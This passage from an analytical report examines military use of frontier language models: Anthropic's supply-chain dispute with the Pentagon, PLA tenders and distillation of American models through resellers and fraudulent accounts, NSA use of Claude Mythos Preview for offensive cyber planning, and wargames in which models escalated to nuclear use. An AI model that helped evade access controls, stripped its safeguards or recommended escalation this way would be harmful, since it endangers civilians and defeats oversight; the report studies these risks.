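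The government did not rebut these estimates, but the actual outcome was less severe. The estimates assume that Anthropic would lose all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors, and Lin suspended the orders behind that assumption on 26 March. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The government pointed out that Anthropic's market value had meanwhile risen, and the company was in talks with several agencies about its newer model, Mythos.

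The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work on them. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department described the § 3252 designation fairly narrowly in the California case. It said contractors could use Claude for civilian customers, and even to write software for a military system under an ordinary licence, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

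Cautious companies may go further than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping can be sensible for a firm that earns most of its money from the Pentagon, even if the legal risk is small, because a rival's model costs about the same and raises no questions. The government can therefore cause some of the boycott's damage without enforcing it, even though it conceded that the boycott was illegal.

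CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what may count as one. A company that has watched this happen can estimate the consequences of refusing before negotiations begin, and that may influence the next contract more than anything the Pentagon's lawyers write into it.

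### Which forms of the claim the dispute supports

The weak claim, that some military will use a released model, was already true of Claude before the dispute. The dispute also showed that a developer's later objection may not stop the use, because the installed copy keeps working, so a developer that wants to keep its model out of a war has to decide that before delivering it.

This case gives little support to the middle claim. Anthropic chose to become a supplier in 2024 without being pressured, and it lost most of its position with the Pentagon because the Pentagon expelled it. A company can evidently stop supplying the military and stay at the frontier, at least for the nine months so far. That is evidence about whether supplying can be undone, not about whether release leads to it.

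Whether the strong claim held depends on which version is meant. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause from its suppliers in general and got other companies to accept all lawful uses, as one would expect of a large buyer with several sellers to choose from. As of November, Anthropic had neither signed the clause nor gone out of business, and Amodei still ran the company. Thompson's prediction that a developer must submit or be destroyed by the state has therefore failed so far, although the state clearly tried to do serious damage. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the ruling in place, the next secretary will have a tested legal means of excluding a company that refuses, which would make Thompson's version more plausible.

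How much the government can get from developers also depends on which court understood the motive correctly. If Hegseth punished Anthropic for airing the quarrel in public, as Lin found, a developer that refuses quietly may lose only the contract. Refusing quietly would not protect a developer if he excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential term, as the D.C. Circuit held. Lin also inferred from one government filing that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the terms on 27 February, because officials claimed to fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. If so, the designation was useless for getting Anthropic to sign, though it may have influenced other companies.

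Several features of this case may not recur. Capable rivals were ready to sign. The government had accepted the same two exclusions under both Biden and Trump before it changed its mind, so the outcome depended partly on the particular officials involved. The country went to war within days of the break, which made the D.C. Circuit reluctant to interfere. Anthropic also had a large commercial business to fall back on, and a start-up dependent on defence contracts would have had much less freedom to refuse. It is not known what the Pentagon would have done if OpenAI and Google had also refused, as many of their employees wanted.

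The dispute's effect on other developers may matter most and is the hardest to observe. If Henderson is right about the choice the ruling creates, some companies will accept terms they dislike because of what happened to Anthropic, and their contracts will look like ordinary voluntary agreements.

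## Whether the form of release decides who can use a model

Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because the Pentagon could get new Claude models only from Anthropic and its partners. A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer withhold the model from anyone, while one that gives a model only to chosen customers can turn away almost everybody. These differences should matter little if any form of release leads to military use. But if military use depends on the form of release, a developer can still influence which armed forces get its model and how soon.

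### Open weights and the Chinese military

The best-known early case involved Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had further trained an early version of Llama on military material to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering commanders' questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised. ChatBIT was a prototype, and the paper did not say whether any unit had put it into service.

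Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged in June of that year that Chinese military intelligence very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. Part of its evidence came from patent applications, which describe system designs but don't show that anyone has built them.

By then the PLA was asking mainly for DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that released its R1 model in January 2025. A Reuters review, published in Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek. These were a tiny share of the some 4.5 million notices that the PLA's purchasing platform posts in six months, at around 25,000 a day. But some had already led to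 contracts, most of them with private companies.

Two later sources add to the list. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of PLA procurement documents. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records that two US House committees published in November. The examples below differ considerably in what they prove.

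| Date | Model | Purpose | What the record shows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Military office network | Tender | Prokerala |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek | Norinco P60, a self-driving combat-support vehicle | Product on display | Taipei Times |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek | Aircraft research at a state-owned manufacturer | Use, by a senior engineer's account | Jamestown Foundation |
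| 2025 | DeepSeek | Drone swarms' decisions about small aerial targets | University patent filing | Taipei Times |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis | Tender | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Command information system | Tender for servers | Prokerala |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents | Request for comments | Prokerala |
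| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Range for practising cyberattacks | Tender | Prokerala |

None of these records shows a unit using a language model in an operation, and the House committees did not identify a unit that had. The July 2026 tender called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a notice from March 2025, so the tender and the notice may concern the same project. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed of the assessments is not evidence of their quality.

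McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models. Their evidence is mostly requests for proposals, which show that a unit wanted something and was prepared to pay for it. They concede that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The Jamestown Foundation has slightly better evidence. It reports that some pilots were under way by October 2025, but still calls adoption "nascent". The PLA has clearly sought these models for serious military work and has probably begun to use some of them, but how much it depends on them is unknown.

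The tenders are also weaker evidence about open weights than they look, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese companies. If they had kept their weights secret, the PLA could still have bought access or asked for a private copy, and they would have found it hard to refuse. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for iFlytek's models, although iFlytek's main products are proprietary. The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but they do not say what the visitors discussed. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

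ChatBIT is therefore the better test of whether the form of release matters, even though it was only a prototype built on an old model. Meta would not have sold Llama to the PLA, but the researchers didn't need to buy it because its weights were open. Open weights determine whether a military can get a model at all when the developer would turn it away, but they are a convenience for a military whose own country has capable developers. In May 2026, for example, the PLA required that four companies' models run on a network with no internet connection, and open weights let it do this without negotiating with all four.

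### Why a licence cannot control a copied model

To enforce a ban on military use, a developer has to learn that a military is using its model, prove the model is its own, find a court with power over the user, and win an order the user will obey. Open weights make each step harder. A downloaded copy doesn't have to send anything back to the developer, and it can't if it runs on a sealed network. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper.

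Proof is difficult because copies change. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, points out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) put downloads of the Qwen family at over 700 million. If a few of those copies were in military hands, Alibaba would have no practical way to find them.

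A court could not do much for Meta either. An American judge could not expect a Chinese military institute to obey an order to delete its copy of the model, and a Chinese judge is unlikely to issue one. Meta also can't rely on technical safeguards, which a user can strip from a powerful open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

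A licence binds people who can be sued. Lockheed Martin and Scale AI had reason to want Meta's permission before using Llama for American defence work, and Meta gave it within days of the ChatBIT report. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American contractors more than it restrained the PLA. This is a strong argument against relying on a licence to keep a published model away from a hostile military.

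*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues instead that open weights suit a government best because no supplier can withdraw them. That is true of the copy a government holds, but the Pentagon's installed copies of Claude were just as safe from withdrawal. In both cases the government needs the developer for the next model, and a developer that has published weights can stop publishing them. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, foreign users would keep the versions they had, while the PLA would presumably keep getting new ones.

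### What paid access can prevent

Besides filtering requests and closing accounts, a developer that sells access can check who its customers are and bar whole countries. Anthropic says it offers no commercial access in China or to firms controlled by the Chinese government, and that it monitors for violations. Customers in a banned country can get around these controls through a reseller in a permitted one, who opens accounts and passes on their requests. The developer sees only the reseller's name and payment card, and if it closes one account, the reseller can open another.

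The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. These developers were AI companies, not military units, but anyone willing to pay a reseller can get access the same way.

Some people linked to the Chinese military have used American models despite the restrictions. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the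 summaries. That model could run entirely inside the PLA's networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

Both groups used a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The trainer sends a strong model many prompts, saves its answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, then trains a smaller model to give similar answers. The smaller model learns only what the saved answers demonstrate, so it is usually a partial copy. But its owner can run it anywhere, and closing the account used to collect the answers does not delete them. Anthropic adds that the copy may lose the original's safeguards.

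These cases do not show a military using a frontier model. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. Both groups published research, which is not evidence of fielded use. The figure of 80 also overstates how many times the PLA copied an American language model, because some of the other papers in the review describe distillation without any evident link to one. For example, a paper from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology is about shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone.

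A military may also gain a closed model's abilities by using an open model distilled from it. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cites a 2025 House committee report that found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models to create R1. If so, OpenAI's closed models contributed to software that the PLA later requested by name. As support, Mahmood mentions that DeepSeek's base model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because a model can pick up the phrase from the many ChatGPT answers on the web. Chinese developers have generally disputed such accusations, and Moonshot denied one about its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

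Paid access prevents ordinary operational use by a hostile military. An army that planned strikes through a reseller's account would be sending its plans to a company in the enemy's country. The company could read the plans, report them or cut the connection at the worst moment. The researchers in Unit 96941 took that risk seriously enough to build their own model. The developer's home military does not face this risk, and the Pentagon has its own version of ChatGPT.

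### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. In tests it found thousands of previously unknown flaws and became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organisations, only twelve of which it named, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

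The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, was one of the others. Axios reported this on 19 April, citing two sources, one of whom said use was spreading within the department. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. It had allowed six months for phasing out Claude, but that can hardly explain the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, which came out after the order to remove Anthropic's products.

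Civilian agencies wanted the model too. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House budget office told agencies it was looking into whether they could use Mythos. An administration official said that every agency "except War" wanted Anthropic's models, though the NSA's conduct suggests that part of the Pentagon wanted them as well. A centre in the Commerce Department was reportedly testing Mythos, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

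The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that defends against hackers and helps to protect banks and power plants, lacked access to Mythos in April, though Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. It received full access in June, before the White House had set clear rules for using the model, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA, an intelligence agency within the department that was excluding Anthropic, had received access two months earlier. Its British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

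Little is public about the terms. Most organisations with access used Mythos to scan their own systems, and the NSA's red teams, which attack its networks to test them, received their authority through Glasswing. Officially, Anthropic kept its two exclusions. But TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the NSA moving from its own systems to Microsoft's, and then exploring offensive operations.

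The Financial Times had reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help with this. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) says it is unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model. If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic was helping one part of the Pentagon prepare cyberattacks while another part shut the company out. That help was consistent with Anthropic's policy, because its terms for the Pentagon had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January.

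The White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials worried about security and believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Glasswing later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

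In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic that forced the company to pull back its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some NSA analysts lost access as a result, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations.

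With Mythos, the government went further than the strong claim requires by limiting who else could have the model. It did so while still losing the argument over Anthropic's exclusions. A state can therefore have a lot of power over a model's release but less over the developer's contract terms.

### Whether withholding a model makes states want it more

One administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. On this view, refusing to publish the model helped advertise it, because every security agency learned from the announcement that the model could do something its maker considered dangerous, and so had a reason to check its own systems before somebody else did. Limited computing capacity may have added to the pressure, since each new customer would compete for it with the agencies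 that already had access. The Next Web concludes that the government "apparently sought to monopolise" Mythos through the NSA, but that is the outlet's interpretation, and the model's later spread to 150 organisations doesn't fit it well.

A restricted release makes a state's demand for a model more visible and turns it into a negotiation, but whether it makes the demand larger is much less clear. Agencies had to ask for Mythos, so officials talked about it and reporters heard. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, an agency could have signed up like any other customer, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Hackers would have had it too, so the need to test government networks would have been more urgent.

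Restriction kept the model from many people who would have wanted it, but imperfectly and not for long. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised users got in through an outside contractor. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The comparison covers one ability and comes from a competitor of Zhipu's, but the US government's standards institute also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber work. On that evidence, the restricted release delayed wide military access to this kind of ability by about five months.

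### Release or capability

The NSA got Mythos without a public release, so military use doesn't require one. But giving the model to 40 organisations was itself a release, and if the NSA was among the first of them, that release was also the start of the military use. The case therefore isn't evidence that capability alone explains what happened, or of what a state would do about a model that its developer kept entirely to itself.

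In these cases, how much the form of release matters depends on whether the military belongs to the developer's own government or to a rival. A developer's own government can buy a model, negotiate for it or put pressure on the company, so the form of release has little effect on whether it gets the model, though it may affect the date and the price. The PLA's tenders for Chinese models and the NSA's use of Mythos both fit this pattern. A rival government can do none of those things. It got Llama because Meta published the weights, and it got partial copies of GPT-3.5 and Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic sold access. The form of release therefore matters a great deal for a rival until someone else publishes an equally good model.

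Officials also learn what is possible from a model's release. Anthropic had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos, so some officials knew what it could do before they could use it. Officials can evidently learn this from a briefing instead of a release, and presumably from a demonstration or a leak too.

The best way to separate the effect of release from that of capability would be to find a powerful model that officials knew about but nobody outside the company could use. If officials sought it as eagerly as they sought Mythos, knowing about its capability would be enough to explain their interest. If they showed interest only once other customers had the model, release would matter in its own right. Developers' correspondence with governments about unreleased models would settle this, but almost none of it is public.

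Procurement dates would help show whether capability or access drives demand among rivals. If capability does, the PLA should start requesting a type of system soon after any country demonstrates it, whereas if access does, requests should cluster after the weights are published. Tenders involving DeepSeek increased through 2025, after R1 came out, which favours the access explanation. But R1 was also the first Chinese model to show that level of reasoning, so the capability and the weights arrived together. The comparison would be cleaner if a Chinese developer sold a leading model for a year before publishing its weights.

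## Whether the models are reliable enough for military work

Amodei excluded fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought frontier models were not yet reliable enough, while Pentagon officials treated the exclusion as policy made by a vendor. Which description fits better depends partly on whether commanders can see the models' mistakes. If they can't, the exclusion is a technical limit, like the limit on an uncertified jet, and the developer may know things about the product that the buyer doesn't. But the developer has little special knowledge to offer about mistakes that commanders can see and correct, and a limit based on those is mainly an opinion about how to fight.

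A model that makes mistakes at the same rate in two jobs can be reliable enough for one and not the other, because some mistakes are much easier to notice. Anyone who looks for a mistranslated place name on a map will quickly find the error. But a summary of forty reports that leaves out the one contradicting the rest reads as smoothly as a good summary, and the reader would have to go through all forty to notice the omission.

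Hidden failures would justify limits, but they wouldn't determine who should set them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a vendor's restrictions and updates can narrow what a military is able to do, even though the vendor has no command authority. They want the state to own the software that routes requests, applies restrictions and keeps records, and to treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their paper is conceptual and promotes their own design, but the position is coherent, because someone can think the models are unreliable and still want the Pentagon rather than Anthropic to set the limits.

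### Models as players in wargames

One way to test a model's military judgement is to have it play a wargame. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which eight invented countries dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. In each run, a single model played all eight, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

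No model significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one. The fifth model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. It once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it." This is a warning about leaving out safety training altogether, which is a much bigger step than the Pentagon's reported request for models that seldom refuse.

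*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more than the experts did, so they were not uniformly more aggressive.

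The models were also poor at simulating a team of advisers. The simulated advisers hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the team's decisions. An officer who asks one of these models to argue the other side may just get their own view repeated back.

Developers replaced all these models long ago. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three later ones in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers and moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A player could announce one move and make another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent.

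| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one to simulate accidents, whereas Gemini chose all-out war itself. The game offered eight ways of making concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

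GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Even so, a buyer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it almost too timid.

A newer experiment found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They asked each model 9,514 versions of the questions five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent for the Chinese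 model ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon, but they don't recommend any model for nuclear decisions.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so a difference between models can't explain the whole gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions across the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with any nuclear use would be 1 − 0.98^31, or 47 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from tension that builds up over a game, or from Payne's scenarios, in some of which a player was told that its opportunity might not come again.

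Models have seemed gentler in other games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models began close to the human pattern and moved away from it in later rounds, but they justified their choices mostly by appealing to stability and coordination, with little adversarial reasoning. No single one of these games is enough to show that language models are generally hawkish or dovish.

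### What a text simulation can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that a wargame between models provides evidence about how models behave, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that models escalate because of what they are trained on. Strategists have published far more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, where developers can't collect them. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because developers don't disclose their training data.

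A high rate of escalation also means little without a human rate to compare it with. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of eight models in a bargaining game over Greenland, notes the same gap and proposes filling it with policy students or experts. Human players would still be an imperfect standard. According to an article in War on the Rocks, wargames give people a strong bias toward action that they don't have in reality. Most of these games also left out options that a real staff would have, such as waiting a day, calling an ally or asking for better imagery.

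So the games can't show how often a model would recommend force to a real headquarters. They are better evidence of inconsistency, which a researcher can measure without knowing the right answer. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

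A commander is unlikely to notice this inconsistency. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in answer to a question. A commander who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of getting a milder answer, and nothing in that answer shows that another attempt might produce the threat. After five attempts, the chance of never seeing the threat is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. An operator can make a model repeat its answer by lowering the randomness setting, but the repeated answer may be just as bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

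The explanation a model gives with its answer is also a poor safeguard. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear attack. An officer reading that caveat might assume the recommendation already took it into account.

### Reliance on machine advice

Most military uses keep a person between the model and the action, so much depends on how that person uses the model's advice. Rivera and colleagues warn that people facing complicated decisions may come to carry out a model's proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would in practice leave the decisions to the model. This is a prediction, because their experiment did not test how people respond to a model's advice. The tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, is much older than language models.

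In a well-known case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews had only seconds to respond and no separate information to help them catch the error. Pentagon reviewers later concluded that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software.

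Wei and Shu likewise find the phrase "human in the loop" too vague. They would require that staff can reject an output without disrupting their work and can see which model, version and data produced it, that difficult cases go automatically to a more senior person, and that no output can trigger force by itself. These conditions are sensible, but a targeting cell could meet all four and still approve bad targets if it has only a minute to review each one.

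Judging by staff numbers, that problem could become severe. The Army corps using Maven did the targeting work of 2,000 people with 20, so the staff time spent on each target fell by 99 per cent if output was the same. Some of the lost time was surely wasted on copying data between programs, but some of it may have let analysts notice that a photograph was old. The saving is a gain in speed and doesn't measure accuracy, and a commander who cuts the staff to match can no longer do the job without relying on the machine. The Pentagon's tests of each new model may contain better evidence, but outsiders can't see the results.

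### The Minab school strike

The most serious error attributed to military AI in 2026 occurred on 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

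People began drawing lessons about AI from the strike on the school in Minab long before any investigators had reported their findings. By late March, a Ukrainian drone developer was telling Military Times that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). But a Tomahawk normally flies to a target that people have given it, so the question is how the school got onto the target list.

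The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, whose main finding Erfan (2026) relays in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan uses the newsletter to campaign against the Trump administration, and the headline overstates the article, which lists AI as one of several causes. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry had left the role of AI unresolved.

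Nobody has publicly established that a language model picked the school. Maven included Claude at the time, along with vision software and stored intelligence, and a recommendation from the platform could have come from any of these or a combination. If the stored record wrongly listed the building as military, a model could have repeated that existing error. In that case, the overreliance that the officials described may have been a failure to carry out a check. Erfan writes that the system was doing work that used to take human analysts hours, which fits that reading.

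Outdated information can lead to deadly strikes even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had located the wrong building and the databases meant to catch such errors were out of date. To show that AI made the difference in Minab, investigators would have to establish that the older, slower procedure would probably have caught the error. The full review may contain evidence on this, but the published accounts of it don't settle the question.

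The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the US military had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. The two changes are compatible. If a program that searches for stale records wrongly flags a sound one, an analyst loses some time, but a wrong target proposed by a program may get people killed. The danger of using AI for verification is that staff stop looking for the errors it misses.

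Shabibi's (2026) investigation of Maven's early years, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claims that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn*, the version published by the monitoring group Airwars, makes clear that the evidence comes from Somalia. The military was using an early form of Maven there, years before the platform included a language model. The rise in deaths is also weak evidence that Maven caused harm, because the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia and carried out many more of them in the same period. The lack of evidence for better accuracy does count against officials who cite greater precision as an established benefit.

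### The comparison with tired people

Defenders of military AI can reply that the real alternative to the machine is a staff that has been awake for twenty hours, not the perfect officer critics compare it with. The history of human error strongly supports this reply. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A machine that relied on that data instead of the crew's reports might have saved the passengers.

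The reply is right about the standard of comparison but doesn't show that current models meet it. The proper test would compare a staff that uses a model with an equally tired staff that doesn't, giving both the same files, including some that are deliberately out of date. Lamparth and colleagues compared models alone with experts alone, and the experts were taking part in an exercise, not working overnight during an air campaign.

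The number of mistakes depends on how many targets a staff approves as well as on its error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tired staff approves 50 targets a day and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, which is two bad targets. A model halves the error rate to 2 per cent but lets the same staff approve 500 targets a day, of which ten are bad. Supporters could truthfully say that AI made targeting twice as accurate, and critics that it led to five times as many mistakes. If the commander instead had the staff spend the time saved on checking the original 50, they would probably make fewer mistakes than in either case.

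Officers also differ in the mistakes they make, so a second reader often catches what the first missed. Two headquarters that use the same model on the same data may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Checking the result with another developer's model would help somewhat, though less if both models were trained on much the same text.

### Which uses the evidence supports

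The case for using models is strongest for work that somebody can easily check against a source, such as a first draft, a rough translation, a search that returns the original documents, or a summary whose reader can open the reports behind it. Panda and Reddie, who reject models as substitutes for human players, recommend them for writing wargame scenarios and sorting hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. The case is also strong for finding flaws in a military's own software, because an engineer can test whether a reported flaw is real, and models such as Mythos have proved very good at this work. The evidence also favours using a model as an additional check on target records, provided the existing human checks stay.

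The public evidence shows that models speed up the work of ranking targets and comparing plans, but not that they make it more accurate. Such use is defensible when the reviewers have time, can see the underlying intelligence and could realistically say no. It is much harder to defend when they have only a minute for each target. A single answer from a model is also not a sound basis for deciding whether to escalate a crisis, because models often give a different answer when asked the same question again.

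None of these experiments or investigations supports letting a language model select and attack people without supervision. Purpose-built systems that shoot down missiles are a separate matter, with their own record of successes and failures. On present evidence, Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons is a reasonable engineering judgement, regardless of who should have the authority to make it. The Pentagon could overturn that judgement by testing a complete weapon under realistic conditions and letting outsiders examine the error rates.

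## What developers can still decide

A developer that thinks its model is unfit for some military use can decline to sell it, exclude that use in the contract, train the model to refuse, control the computers it runs on, monitor how people use it, publish the terms, or stop supplying it. Most of these measures depend on the customer's cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI combined them very differently in their dealings with the Pentagon.

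### Whether to sell, and under what kind of contract

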